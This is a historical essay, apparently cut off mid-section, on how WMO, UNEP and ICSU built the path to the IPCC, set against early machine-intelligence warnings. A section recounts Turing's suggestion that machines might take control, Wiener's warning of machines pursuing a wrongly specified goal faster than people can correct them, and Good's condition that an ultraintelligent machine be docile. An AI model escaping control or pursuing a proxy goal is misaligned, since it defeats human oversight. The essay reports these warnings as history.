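# From Villach 1985 to the IPCC: how intergovernmental bodies took up climate risk, and why machine-intelligence risk had no comparable host

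## What an intergovernmental scientific host is, and the two sets of warnings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of governments that reviews research on climate change and reports on it to those governments. Two United Nations organisations created it in 1988, some thirty years after scientists began systematic measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. The worry that machines might come to exceed human intelligence, or escape human control, is about as old as those measurements. The mathematician Alan Turing raised it on British radio in 1951. In August 2025, 37 years after the IPCC was created, the General Assembly established the first United Nations scientific panel on the subject, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution 79/325.

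An intergovernmental body has states as its members, represented by official delegates. A non-governmental scientific body has academies, scientific unions or professional societies as its members. Either can organise a scientific assessment, which is an expert review of existing research written to inform decisions. Governments receive an assessment by academies as outside advice, but when they belong to the assessing body, they have usually helped choose the question.

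### The climate warning

Sunlight passes largely unhindered through the atmosphere and warms the land and sea, which give off the energy as infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide, methane and some rarer gases absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down. With more of these gases in the air, radiation escapes to space from higher, colder layers. Cold air radiates less, so the planet takes in more energy than it loses and warms until the two balance again. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide faster than oceans and plants remove it.

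The meteorologist Zillman (2009) points out in *A History of Climate Activities* that the basic physics has been understood for more than a century. The climate warning therefore had a head start on any warning about computers, but until the late 1950s it lacked a good record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Charles David Keeling began that record on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, with funding from the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide campaign of coordinated observation. By 1961 he had data showing a steady rise, according to the International Science Council, an umbrella organisation of academies and scientific unions.

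### Three organisations

Forecasters needed weather readings from other countries long before climate change became a concern. In the nineteenth century they formed an International Meteorological Organization to exchange data and standardise measurements. (Zillman dates it to 1873; the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026) dates it to 1879.) The directors of national weather services mostly ran it, but it had no official status in any nation and depended on voluntary contributions, and weather services often ignored it. In 1947 diplomats in Washington negotiated a convention that made meteorology an intergovernmental matter, with each government appointing an official representative. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) replaced the earlier body in 1951 and soon became a UN agency. Its members are states and territories, 188 by 2009, and their national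 weather services do most of the work.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) is younger than WMO, and the General Assembly set it up after the 1972 Stockholm conference on the human environment. It is a programme within the UN, not a separate treaty organisation like WMO, but states also govern it. In the 1970s and 1980s, a council of 58 governments elected by the General Assembly set its policy.

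The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), the forerunner of today's International Science Council, brought together national academies and the international unions of particular disciplines, such as the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics, founded in 1919. ICSU and its unions ran an International Polar Year in 1932–33 with the old meteorological organisation, and the scientists called in diplomats only where they had to. But no state belonged to ICSU, and it could not commit a government to anything. It was also mostly academic, and the American Institute of Physics describes its later negotiations with WMO as ponderous and sometimes frustrating.

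### What a host supplies

"Host" here means a standing international body that can commission an assessment of a risk and present the result to governments. Such a body supplies five things.

1. Member governments. States belong to it and send delegates, so its business is already partly theirs. The meteorologists of the 1930s ran an international organisation without this, and their leaders concluded that they needed official standing.
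2. Money and staff. Joining the UN system brought the meteorologists organisational and financial support, along with an authority that their earlier organisation never had.
3. Shared measurements. Members agree on what to observe, when and how. This is dull work. The World Weather Watch, the observing network that WMO organised in the 1960s, had to settle how many times a day a station should measure the wind. The American Institute of Physics nonetheless treats those standards as the foundation for everything scientists could later say about climate change.
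4. Authority to commission assessments. In 1974 a special session of the General Assembly called on WMO to study climate change. WMO appointed a panel of experts, whose final report appeared in 1977.
5. A route to a decision-making assembly. WMO's members meet in a World Meteorological Congress, which can start programmes and instruct officials. When scientists at Villach, in Austria, issued a statement on greenhouse warming in 1985, the next Congress took it up.

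Political scientists use a wider, overlapping term, "international regime". John Ruggie, in a 1975 paper that the American Institute of Physics discusses, defined it as a set of expectations, rules, plans and financial commitments that a group of states has accepted. He gave the coordination among national weather bureaus as a leading example. Such a regime, like the one for the telephone system, can run for decades without assessing any risk. A host must also be able to ask experts what is happening and make governments hear the answer.

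By the mid-1970s WMO had all five. ICSU lacked member governments and an assembly of states, so it was not a host in this sense, though it was a very useful partner for one.

Hardly any of these organisations existed to deal with climate risk. Until the middle of the century, climatologists mainly studied regions, and they thought a place's climate depended on its latitude and on nearby mountains and ocean currents, and very little on the rest of the planet. The American Institute of Physics concludes that none of the early organisations did much to advance climate research. Governments paid for weather data because they wanted forecasts, sometimes urgently. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, President Truman pressed Stalin for weather readings from Siberia because he was planning an invasion of Japan. Presidents had little time for technical details, so they left the negotiations to mid-level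 diplomats, who relied on their national weather experts. Scientists therefore wrote much of the agenda, which was unusual in international affairs.

### The machine-intelligence warnings

A machine-intelligence warning is a claim by an expert that machines may come to exceed human intelligence or escape human control. Novelists raised the idea first, and early computer scientists kept citing Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). Three texts from the 1950s and 1960s made the claim on technical grounds.

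The BBC's Third Programme broadcast Turing's *Can digital computers think?* on 15 May 1951. In most of the talk, Turing argued that a computer could deserve to be called a brain. He explained that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can work out what any other calculating machine would do and print the same answers. If a brain is also a machine, and if calculation could in principle predict its behaviour, then a computer with enough storage and speed could imitate a brain too. He allowed that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions. He also thought that imitating a brain would need at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester computer, and that nobody yet knew how to write the program.

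In a few sentences near the end, Turing warns that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept such machines subservient, say by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity, which people don't worry about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". He proposed no remedy, and finished by hoping that the attempt to build a thinking machine would help people understand their own thinking.

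Turing went further in a second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), which he gave on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service discussion programme made in Manchester. The regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing suggested that once machines started to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel. Both talks contain a good deal of irony, and scholars still disagree about how much of this he meant.

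Norbert Wiener meant his warning seriously. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which he named cybernetics. On 27 December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on the promotion of human welfare, and *Science* published a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it and must therefore always remain open to human correction.

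His evidence was a program that played checkers. It adjusted the weights it gave to different features of the game in light of past results, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could clearly beat its programmer, who had written every instruction but still could not foresee its tactics. Wiener saw two dangers in this. The first is that machines can act faster than people can understand them. People may eventually be able to understand whatever a machine does, but if they understand it only after the machine has finished, they cannot prevent a disaster. An off switch is not enough if nobody knows in time that they should press it. He compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his own limbs.

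The other danger is giving a machine the wrong goal. A bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. The military case was worse. Engineers could not train a learning machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so they would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener therefore warned that people had better be sure "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", the sentence that later writers on AI have quoted most. He thought that for a long time the brain would be better than machines at some level, though that level might keep shifting upwards, and he did not claim that machines were close to overtaking it. He asked his audience of scientists to make their understanding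 of machines keep pace with the machines' performance, and to use their imagination about where new powers might lead.

The third text is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people so seldom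 made this point outside science fiction.

That condition about docility is most of the warning. The chapter opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and about four of its fifty-odd pages discuss such machines and their value. Much of the rest is about memory, meaning and a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, because Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was writing for people who might build it. The text was based on talks at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at sessions on artificial intelligence at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963, according to his note on its origins, which is reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

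The three warnings went to radio listeners, to a committee of American scientists and to specialists in brains and computers. Neither Turing nor Wiener asked a government or an international organisation to look into the matter, and Good mainly wanted someone to get on with building the machine. In the same years, hardly anyone was asking governments to assess greenhouse warming either. Climate change was a low priority for the International Geophysical Year, but some of its funding reached Keeling, and the American Institute of Physics reckons that without it his warning signal might have come a decade or more later. Wiener's closest equivalent to Keeling's curve was evidence from a game of checkers, and there was no network of stations to repeat the measurement.

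### Timeline, 1947 to 2026

The climate dates up to 1992 mostly follow Zillman and the American Institute of Physics. The right-hand column includes two computing organisations: the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a federation of national computing societies, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI), a body of states based in Rome.

| Year | Climate | Computing and machine intelligence |
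|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Governments negotiate the World Meteorological Convention | |
| 1951 | WMO replaces the International Meteorological Organization | Turing gives his radio talks |
| 1957–58 | International Geophysical Year; Keeling's carbon dioxide record begins | |
| 1960 | | *Science* prints Wiener's lecture; national computing societies found IFIP |
| 1961 | UN General Assembly calls on WMO and ICSU to collaborate on weather and climate | |
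| 1965 | | Good publishes his chapter on ultraintelligent machines |
| 1967 | WMO and ICSU set up the Global Atmospheric Research Programme | |
| 1972 | Stockholm conference, which leads to UNEP | |
| 1974 | General Assembly calls on WMO to study climate change | |
| 1979 | First World Climate Conference; WMO establishes the World Climate Programme | |
| 1985 | Villach conference | |
| 1986 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | |
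| 1988 | WMO and UNEP create the IPCC, which first meets in November | IBI closes |
| 1990 | IPCC completes its First Assessment Report | |
| 1992 | Governments sign the UN climate convention in Rio de Janeiro | |
| 2023 | | Bletchley summit, which leads to the International AI Safety Report |
| 2025 | | General Assembly establishes the UN scientific panel on AI |
| 2026 | The IPCC is 38 years old | First full calendar year of the UN panel |

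## The International Geophysical Year and the Global Atmospheric Research Programme, 1957 to 1980

Governments in the Cold War wanted prestige and information about each other as well as better forecasts. Scientists later used the networks built for these purposes to warn about climate change. Meteorologists welcomed the money because they had learned over some seventy-five years how little they could do without it.

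### From volunteers to a treaty

The International Meteorological Organization tried to compile a global climate record. In 1905 the French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort proposed a network that would gather weather data from every region by telegraph. His colleagues settled for monthly and annual averages of pressure, temperature and precipitation from about 500 land stations, two for each block of ten degrees of latitude and longitude. The historian Paul Edwards (2006), in *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism*, reports that even this smaller project went badly. Observers used different methods, and most of the readings came by post. The figures for 1911 appeared in 1917, some later volumes took as long as thirteen years, and the series ended with the data for 1932.

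The organisation had no permanent secretariat until 1926, and the secretariat's budget never exceeded $20,000 a year. Many directors of national weather services were nonetheless content to stay unofficial, because they thought of themselves as scientists and feared that official status would make them spokesmen for their governments. Others replied that nobody would keep to a common standard without official status. Their case grew stronger after 1919, when governments agreed rules for international air traffic and set up their own commission, which also dealt with weather reports for aircraft. Those governments did not officially recognise the aviation commission that the meteorologists had founded the same year.

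In 1929, on the eve of the Great Depression, the meteorologists wrote to governments to ask for intergovernmental status, without success. In 1935 they tried to gain it quietly by deciding to send future invitations directly to governments, asking each one to appoint its weather director as an official delegate. By 1939 they had a draft treaty, which they discussed in Berlin. They took it up again after the war, and it became the convention of 1947, which 31 governments signed and which came into force in 1950.

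WMO still could not force its members to follow its decisions. They promised to "do their utmost" to carry them out, but any member could refuse a recommendation by sending the secretary-general its reasons in writing. The Soviet Union and some other countries kept taking readings every two hours, although most members thought every three hours was enough. UN rules also limited full membership to recognised sovereign states, which shut out divided Germany and Communist China. China shared no weather data before 1956.

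The treaty did bring money. WMO's annual budget rose from about $300,000 in the early 1950s to nearly $4 million in 1968. By 1972 WMO and the UN's development programmes had spent about $55 million on weather services in poorer countries, including some 700 expert missions and 1,500 fellowships. WMO wanted the newly independent states to have working weather services, and these states also learned its standards through the training courses and donated instruments. Edwards thinks this achieved much of what the treaty's founders had hoped legal status alone would achieve.

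### The Geophysical Year

In the mid-1950s a small group of scientists set out to coordinate measurements across all of geophysics and to persuade governments to spend an extra billion dollars or so on research. One of them was Harry Wexler, director of research at the United States Weather Bureau. Several thousand scientists from 67 nations took part in the resulting International Geophysical Year of 1957–58.

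The scientists hoped to advance knowledge and their own careers, while the officials who funded the work expected it to have military as well as civilian uses. Jet aircraft and ballistic missiles fly through high-altitude winds, and planners of nuclear war needed to know where the wind would carry fallout. In the 1950s the US Air Force ran the largest weather agency in the world, with about 11,500 staff. Each superpower also hoped to learn about the other and improve its own image. Both announced their first satellites as scientific contributions to the Year, though the rockets had more to do with missiles and spying than with science. The American Institute of Physics leaves open whether governments in a calmer world would have spent so much on studying air and seawater.

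The meteorological programme of the International Geophysical Year used three chains of stations running from pole to pole: one through Europe and Africa, one through the Americas, and one through Japan and Australia. On agreed days, all the stations took readings at the same time. The whole network had about 2,100 surface stations and 650 that measured the upper air. Even so, only one station reported high-level winds for a stretch of the South Pacific spanning a seventh of the Earth's circumference.

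Copies of the data went to centres in the United States, the Soviet Union and Geneva. Computers had no standard storage format yet, so WMO distributed the readings as tiny photographs on cards. A full set of 16,500 cards cost about $6,000. The same data on punch cards would have weighed around thirty tons. The set was not complete until 1961. At WMO's Congress in 1959, some delegates wanted to make the Geneva centre permanent, but most preferred to let each country publish its own readings.

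The official reports of the International Geophysical Year hardly mentioned computer modelling, and climate research benefited from the Year almost by accident. The Year paid for Keeling's carbon dioxide record, the first continuous one, which was probably its most important contribution to the climate question. That work required funding and one determined scientist on one mountain, but not a treaty. During the Year, scientists also began drilling into the Greenland ice, and such drilling eventually gave them a history of past climates.

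### The World Weather Watch

By the end of the 1950s, several countries were using computers to forecast the weather, or planning to. A forecasting program needs readings for a regular grid of points over a very large area, and gaps in the readings harmed these programs' forecasts more than they had harmed those of human forecasters. Satellites could fill many of the gaps. The United States launched TIROS 1, the first of its TIROS weather satellites, on 1 April 1960. In *Global research initiatives in meteorology and climatology*, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin (2010) recalled how remarkable it was to see the Earth and its atmosphere from outside. But scientists still had to check the satellite's readings against measurements from the ground, much of which was in other countries.

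On 25 September 1961 President Kennedy told the UN General Assembly that the United States would propose "further cooperative efforts between all nations in weather prediction and eventually in weather control". Weather control was a serious aim, and had taken about half of the American government's weather research budget through the 1950s. Kennedy mentioned a better understanding of world climate as a side benefit. He had other reasons for the offer. American voters doubted the value of his plans for space, a joint programme would give the United States a view of Soviet science, and if the world came to depend on weather satellites, other governments would find it harder to object to spy satellites passing overhead.

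In December the General Assembly passed resolution 1721, which asked WMO to study how to improve atmospheric science and forecasting. WMO's secretary-general gave the job to Wexler and Victor Bugaev, a leader of the Soviet weather service. Their report, ready for the UN by June 1962, proposed a World Weather Watch. Rasmussen, in *International Cooperation in Meteorology*, quotes their plan for a few world and regional centres that would process everyone's observations and send back the results, so that no national service had to do every step itself. Wexler died that year. WMO's Congress approved the idea in 1963 and adopted a full plan in 1967, after the planners had published more than 25 technical reports that year alone.

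The Watch joined observing, telecommunications and data-processing systems, but national weather services still owned and ran nearly all the equipment. It worked surprisingly well across the Cold War divide, where the habit of exchange was already strong. The Cuban and American weather services had kept up their routine exchanges even during the missile crisis of 1962. But the Soviet Union hid the positions of some of its northern stations, and the US Air Force worked out where they probably were by testing where their readings would fit on several months of weather maps.

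*A Vast Machine* (Edwards, 2011) explains that scientists must process weather readings from around the world before they can combine them into a global picture, because instruments and methods differ between countries and change over time. Most weather satellites measure radiation at the top of the atmosphere, not air temperature. Scientists use computer models to turn these measurements into temperature, pressure and humidity that they can compare with readings from balloons and ground stations.

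Consistent measurement matters even more for climate than for weather. If a station moves its thermometer reading from early morning to noon, its record will show a warming that never happened. A forecaster can tolerate small errors in a single day's map, but errors of that size can distort the search for a change of half a degree over several decades. In his 2006 essay Edwards goes further and argues that scientists and governments came to agree on human-caused warming because the weather network had matured. Measurements accumulated, scientists reconciled records that had seemed to conflict, and nearly every government had its own agency in the network.

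He is persuasive about the temperature record and about governments, which find it awkward to dismiss data from their own weather services. His claim is weaker if it covers the warning as a whole, because the first strong evidence that carbon dioxide was rising came from Mauna Loa before the Watch existed, and the physics of greenhouse warming was older still.

### How the research programme worked

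The Watch was for day-to-day operations. Much of the research talent was in universities, which had ties to ICSU rather than WMO, and a second General Assembly resolution, in December 1962, invited ICSU to plan a research programme alongside WMO. (Zillman traces both requests to the 1961 resolution.) Each organisation formed its own committee, and in 1967, after some tedious negotiation, they set up the Global Atmospheric Research Programme together. Its planners wanted to find out how far ahead the weather could be predicted, and they hoped to extend daily forecasts past two weeks. They also wanted to establish a scientific basis for predicting climate.

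Scientists and governments had separate jobs in the Global Atmospheric Research Programme. A Joint Organizing Committee of twelve scientists set the policy, and panels of specialists designed the individual projects. A small full-time staff in Geneva, led at first by Rolando García of Argentina, did the planning. Boards of government representatives arranged the money, ships and other support. Each country also had a panel to guide its own part, which in the United States was appointed by the National Academy of Sciences. The arrangement involved a great many meetings, but it let scientists choose the questions while the people who controlled the budgets decided separately what they could offer.

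Bolin chaired the organizing committee in its formative years, from 1968 to 1971. He had first worked on the mathematics of atmospheric circulation, devising equations for computer forecasts in Princeton and Stockholm. In 1957 his mentor Carl-Gustaf Rossby encouraged him to study geochemistry, because scientists had started to suspect that the greenhouse effect might become serious. Rossby died soon afterwards, and Bolin took over as director of his institute in Stockholm, according to the European Geosciences Union. He became an expert on how carbon dioxide moves between air, sea and living things, and was among the first to study how polluting particles can cool whole regions.

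Bolin also worked as an organiser during this time. In 1963 he joined an international effort to plan research with the new satellites, and in 1964 he became the first chairman of ICSU's Committee on Atmospheric Sciences, according to Stockholm University's *Bert Bolin*. The American Institute of Physics thinks his colleagues chose him for the new programme less for his science than for his gift for communicating with and inspiring people. He was soft-spoken and listened to people who disagreed with him. It also helped that he came from neutral Sweden. Few people in the 1960s understood carbon dioxide as well as he did, and he also knew how to get Soviet and American scientists to agree on a plan.

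### Two experiments

In the summer of 1974 the programme sent about 40 research ships and a dozen aircraft from 20 nations to the tropical Atlantic, while a satellite observed the same area. Scientists wanted to know how towering clouds carry heat and moisture from warm seas into the atmosphere. These clouds were much smaller than the grid squares of global computer models, so modellers had to estimate their combined effect and needed measurements to do so. The experiment helped researchers better understand how tropical weather systems become organised and how they affect the wider circulation.

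The first global experiment was much larger. It ran from 1 December 1978 to 30 November 1979, with two periods of especially intense observation, and some 140 nations took part. James Rasmussen, who managed its operations centre, described the effort in an anniversary article for the WMO bulletin. Besides the regular stations of the World Weather Watch, it used:

- five satellites in fixed positions over the equator and four in polar orbits;
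- forty ships from 16 nations;
- nine long-range aircraft that dropped instruments on parachutes over tropical oceans;
- about 300 drifting buoys in the Southern Hemisphere;
- balloons that floated at a constant height, released from islands in the Atlantic and Pacific.

The satellite over the Indian Ocean was American, but the European Space Agency controlled it and received its data. Twelve new weather-balloon stations had to be set up, some in very remote places.

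Scientists could not obtain all this through personal contacts, so WMO's Executive Committee formed an intergovernmental panel for the experiment. The panel first met in Geneva in October 1974 (WMO, 1975). Governments used it to negotiate what each would contribute, while the joint committee of scientists oversaw the experiment's design. Officials later took the panel as a model for the IPCC, although its job was quite different. It had to find ships and satellites, and governments did not have to agree on the wording of the findings.

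Most of the Geneva staff were on short-term loan from their governments. Americans and Soviets worked on the same floor as colleagues from Finland, Hungary and Japan. The operations room had a metal-backed world map with coloured magnets marking the ships and stations, and news came in by telephone, telex and fax. Once, a country detained one of the ships for coming too near a disputed island. The Geneva staff asked the crew to keep sending up balloons from port until diplomats could get them released, which soon happened.

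Scientists took several years to process the readings into a full year of standardised weather data on a uniform global grid. WMO used the results to redesign the World Weather Watch. Climate modellers could also use them to test whether their programs reproduced a real year, but one year of data was far too short to show much about long-term warming.

### What the climate programmes inherited

Climate received little attention for most of this period. Some people questioned whether WMO should keep working on it, and in 1975 scientists worldwide published only about 75 papers on any aspect of climate change. But in 1969 WMO's members had called for global monitoring of carbon dioxide, and in 1974 Bolin organised the first international conference to plan a climate research programme, according to the IPCC's *Obituary* of him. When WMO and ICSU started the World Climate Research Programme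 as the successor to the Global Atmospheric Research Programme, they kept the earlier programme's independent scientific committee, small staff and administrative support from WMO.

Many of the same people also stayed involved. Some of the Geneva team moved straight to the new climate programmes, and others went on to lead their national weather services. More than one became his country's permanent representative to WMO. The new programme still had no significant money of its own. Its scientists had to agree on the questions for the next five or ten years, then go home and ask their governments to pay. By 1980 governments had been approving such requests for more than twenty years, usually on the promise of better forecasts.

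## The 1979 World Climate Conference and the World Climate Programme

In the 1970s climate scientists often found UN officials easier to persuade than ministers at home. Climate research had no committed sponsor and relied on small amounts of money from foundations and weak government agencies. Hubert Lamb founded the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in 1971. It was one of very few institutes in the world devoted to climate, but the British government gave it hardly any money. Scientists mostly knew junior officials, who had little influence over their superiors. The American Institute of Physics thinks scientists had better luck with the officials who handled UN business.

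Robert White was the most useful of these officials. He had run the United States Weather Bureau and then the agency in charge of all government meteorology and oceanography, and he also represented his country at WMO. He pushed both WMO and the US government towards climate research, using each one's commitments to press the other.

### Two studies and a conference, 1970 to 1972

In 1970 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted a month-long Study of Critical Environmental Problems (SCEP), whose subjects included climate. All but one of the participants lived in the United States, and some felt that global problems needed a more international group. The following year, experts from 14 nations met in Stockholm for the Study of Man's Impact on Climate (SMIC).

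The SMIC experts could not agree on whether greenhouse gases were warming the Earth more than particle pollution was cooling it. They did agree that human activity might shift the climate dangerously "in the next hundred years". One reason was that warming could melt reflective polar ice and expose a darker surface, which would absorb more heat and speed up the warming. They recommended more computer modelling and a much larger international programme to monitor the environment.

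The organisers planned the SMIC meeting to prepare for the 1972 UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm, and the meeting's report was required reading for the delegates. UNEP, which came out of that conference, made climate research one of many regular concerns in the UN's environmental work.

### Droughts and the request to WMO

Bad harvests did more than carbon dioxide to bring climate before the General Assembly. A five-year drought caused famine in the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara. In 1972 drought struck the Soviet Union, and the warm current called El Niño appeared off Peru. Over the next two years, world food production per person fell more sharply than at any time in the previous two decades. Grain reserves dropped from a normal 20 per cent of world consumption to about 10 per cent. White gave these figures in his opening speech to the conference, printed in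 WMO's *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* (1979), and added that similar swings in climate appear often in the historical record.

Journalists wondered whether the drought and a run of cold northern winters meant an ice age was coming. The General Assembly's 1974 request to WMO was therefore as much about food and possible cooling as about greenhouse gases. According to Zillman, WMO's expert panel largely dismissed the speculation about cooling in its 1977 report and confirmed that scientists generally expected greenhouse warming. But the panel's practical emphasis was on making better use of existing knowledge to cope with natural swings in climate.

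Other UN meetings made similar requests. The 1974 World Food Conference asked WMO and the UN's food organisation to set up a climate warning system, and later conferences on water and on desertification called for a better understanding of climate. WMO responded by planning a World Climate Programme, which the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed before the 1979 conference met.

UNEP took a more direct interest in carbon dioxide. From January 1976 to December 1978 it funded research on energy and climate at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna. *A Systems Study of Energy and Climate* (Williams and Krömer, 1979) reports the results. IIASA also held a workshop in February 1978, whose proceedings, *Carbon Dioxide, Climate and Society* (1978), cover the carbon cycle, the likely effects on climate and the implications for energy strategy.

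### Two weeks in Geneva

WMO's Executive Committee decided in 1977 to hold a World Climate Conference. An organising committee of scientists and representatives of international bodies elected White chairman. In 1978 WMO and ICSU held a workshop in Vienna to plan the conference. The organisers commissioned review papers well in advance and circulated them for comment, and the authors then revised them. In April 1978 IIASA hosted a preliminary review session for the speakers.

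In *The World Climate Conference*, published in the journal *Environmental Conservation*, White (1978) announced the rules for the 1979 conference. The organisers would choose speakers and invited participants for their expertise, while also considering geographical spread, and everyone would attend in a personal capacity. Other qualified people could ask WMO's secretary-general for permission to attend the first week. The invited experts would stay for a second week to write the findings, which WMO would submit to its next Congress that spring.

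The conference opened on 12 February 1979. In the first week, some 350 people from more than 50 countries heard and discussed the papers. There were 24 reviews, and the American geographer Robert Kates wrote a 25th paper, on climate and society, at very short notice. Soviet authors contributed four of the papers, and three Chinese scientists wrote one together. In the second week, more than 120 invited experts split into five working groups. Four dealt with the planned parts of the World Climate Programme, and the fifth with human influence on climate.

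White told the participants that their task was to identify what governments should know, as well as what scientists should do. He asked them not to raise fears beyond what the science supported, and said the conference would achieve much if it could allay fears instead. But he also said that growing dependence on coal might create the most serious threat to the world's climate. He said a warmer world would have winners and losers, and might redistribute wealth arbitrarily. Since one country's energy or water projects might affect the climate of others, he saw a need for a way to produce environmental assessments "that will be accepted by all nations".

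The participants were cautious about carbon dioxide. They thought computer models could estimate its effect on global climate to within a factor of about two, but that nobody yet had conclusions good enough to guide decisions on fossil fuels. Some expected more carbon dioxide to help crops grow. They also noted that restricting fossil fuels in only a few nations would probably make little difference, so any plan would need worldwide agreement. Several papers on quite different subjects, including an economic study, concluded there was no immediate need to regulate human activities to protect the climate.

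Some meteorologists objected strongly to the economists' assumptions and statistical methods, although WMO noted in its summary of the discussions that meteorologists also made questionable assumptions.

### The wording of the declaration

The invited experts unanimously adopted a declaration that opens with an "Appeal to Nations". In it, they called it "urgently necessary" for countries to use existing knowledge of climate, to improve that knowledge, and to foresee and prevent man-made changes that might harm humanity. The last of these comes closest to a call for policy, but the experts proposed no limits on emissions and no deadline for governments to act.

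The conference participants wrote that burning fossil fuels, clearing forests and changing land use had raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about 15 per cent in a century, and that it was still rising by about 0.4 per cent a year. They were less certain about the effects. They thought it "plausible" that the increase could contribute to a gradual warming of the lower atmosphere, especially at high latitudes, but did not estimate how large the warming would be. Parts of the northern hemisphere had cooled slowly over the previous few decades, and they did not know whether that would continue.

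The experts thought it possible that some effects would be detectable before the end of the century and significant before the middle of the next. They thought redirecting much of the world economy, including farming and energy production, would take about as long, if it proved necessary. The American Institute of Physics summarises this passage as advice that governments should start preparing to redirect their economies. Readers could infer that advice from the two dates, but the experts did not give it.

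Besides discussing carbon dioxide, the declaration warns that nuclear war might change the climate on a large scale. It says it would be irresponsible to alter the climate deliberately before scientists understand it well enough to predict the consequences. It lists waste heat, nitrogen fertilisers and the gases used in refrigerators as subjects for further study. Most of its detailed recommendations concern research, better data, and help for countries that need climate information. Zillman notes that it asked all nations to strongly support the proposed World Climate Programme.

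### The World Climate Programme

The Eighth World Meteorological Congress met in Geneva that April and May, two months after the conference. The member governments agreed that WMO should lead the UN's work on climate. They set up the World Climate Programme with four components.

| Component | Main task | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| World Climate Data Programme | Collect, check and exchange climate records | WMO, through its commission for applied climatology |
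| World Climate Applications Programme | Help people who plan farming, water and energy supplies to use climate information | WMO, as lead agency for the whole programme |
| World Climate Impact Study Programme | Study how changes and variations in climate affect societies | UNEP |
| World Climate Research Programme (successor to the Global Atmospheric Research Programme) | Find out how climate works and how far people can predict it | WMO and ICSU jointly |

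WMO's members needed partners because food, health and economics were outside the competence of weather services. They invited UNEP to take charge of the impact studies and asked other UN agencies and ICSU to co-sponsor the whole programme.

Human influence on climate had its own working group at the conference but did not get its own component of the programme. The planners regarded it as relevant to all four components. Much of the programme would have been useful even if carbon dioxide had no effect, because a country building a dam needs rainfall records whether or not the planet is warming. This made the programme easy for governments to support, but it also meant that nobody had the job of reporting regularly on greenhouse warming.

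WMO's Executive Committee had asked the conference to consider whether the UN should hold a meeting of ministers on climate. The Congress discussed that idea and a plan for an intergovernmental body to coordinate the programme, and decided that both were premature. It created a World Climate Programme Office to maintain contact between the programme's components, and urged countries to start their own climate programmes. In June, WMO's secretary-general sent the declaration and the Congress's resolution to the UN in a 12-page document, WMO's *World Climate Programme* (1979), which the UN filed under cooperation and coordination within its own system.

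### What came of it

The conference made little impression outside the field. The American Institute of Physics calls the conference's statement about a possible change in climate "scarcely news". *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) points out that the participants called for no policy action.

The list of papers does not support the International Science Council's harsher claim that the conference dealt almost exclusively with the physics of climate and lacked contributions from other disciplines. Fourteen of the 25 papers were about the effects of climate on people, including papers on disease, forestry, fisheries and the economy, and an oil-industry representative wrote one on offshore drilling. The Council is more convincing when it says that the conference made no attempt, beyond asking for research money, to reach people outside academic circles.

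UNEP's new responsibility for impact studies had more effect than the declaration. To study the effects of warming, UNEP first had to ask how much warming to expect and how soon, which brought it back to carbon dioxide. UNEP's director, the Egyptian biologist Mostafa Tolba, was keen to pursue the question. UNEP, WMO and ICSU held invitation-only workshops at Villach in 1980, 1983 and 1985. To support them, UNEP paid for research at the International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm from 1982 to 1985. Agrawala traces the workshops back to the 1979 conference.

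UNEP might have taken up climate risk without the conference. It had been paying for studies of energy and climate since 1976, and Tolba already knew that carbon dioxide mattered. But interest in climate rose when harvests failed and faded when they recovered. White had complained in Geneva that newspapers and officials were already losing interest after several years of good weather, and by 1978 grain harvests were setting records. After the Congress of 1979, officials at WMO and UNEP no longer needed another famine to justify their work on climate, because they had an office, a division of labour and a resolution from WMO's member governments. The scientists also had a reason to keep meeting.

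## The scientific unions' assessments of carbon dioxide and nuclear winter

In 1979 WMO's member governments started a climate programme without asking anyone to report regularly on greenhouse warming. Academics took on part of that job in the early 1980s. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), which ICSU had set up in 1969, published an assessment of carbon dioxide (SCOPE 29) in 1986. At the same time it ran a study of how a nuclear war would affect the climate (SCOPE 28).

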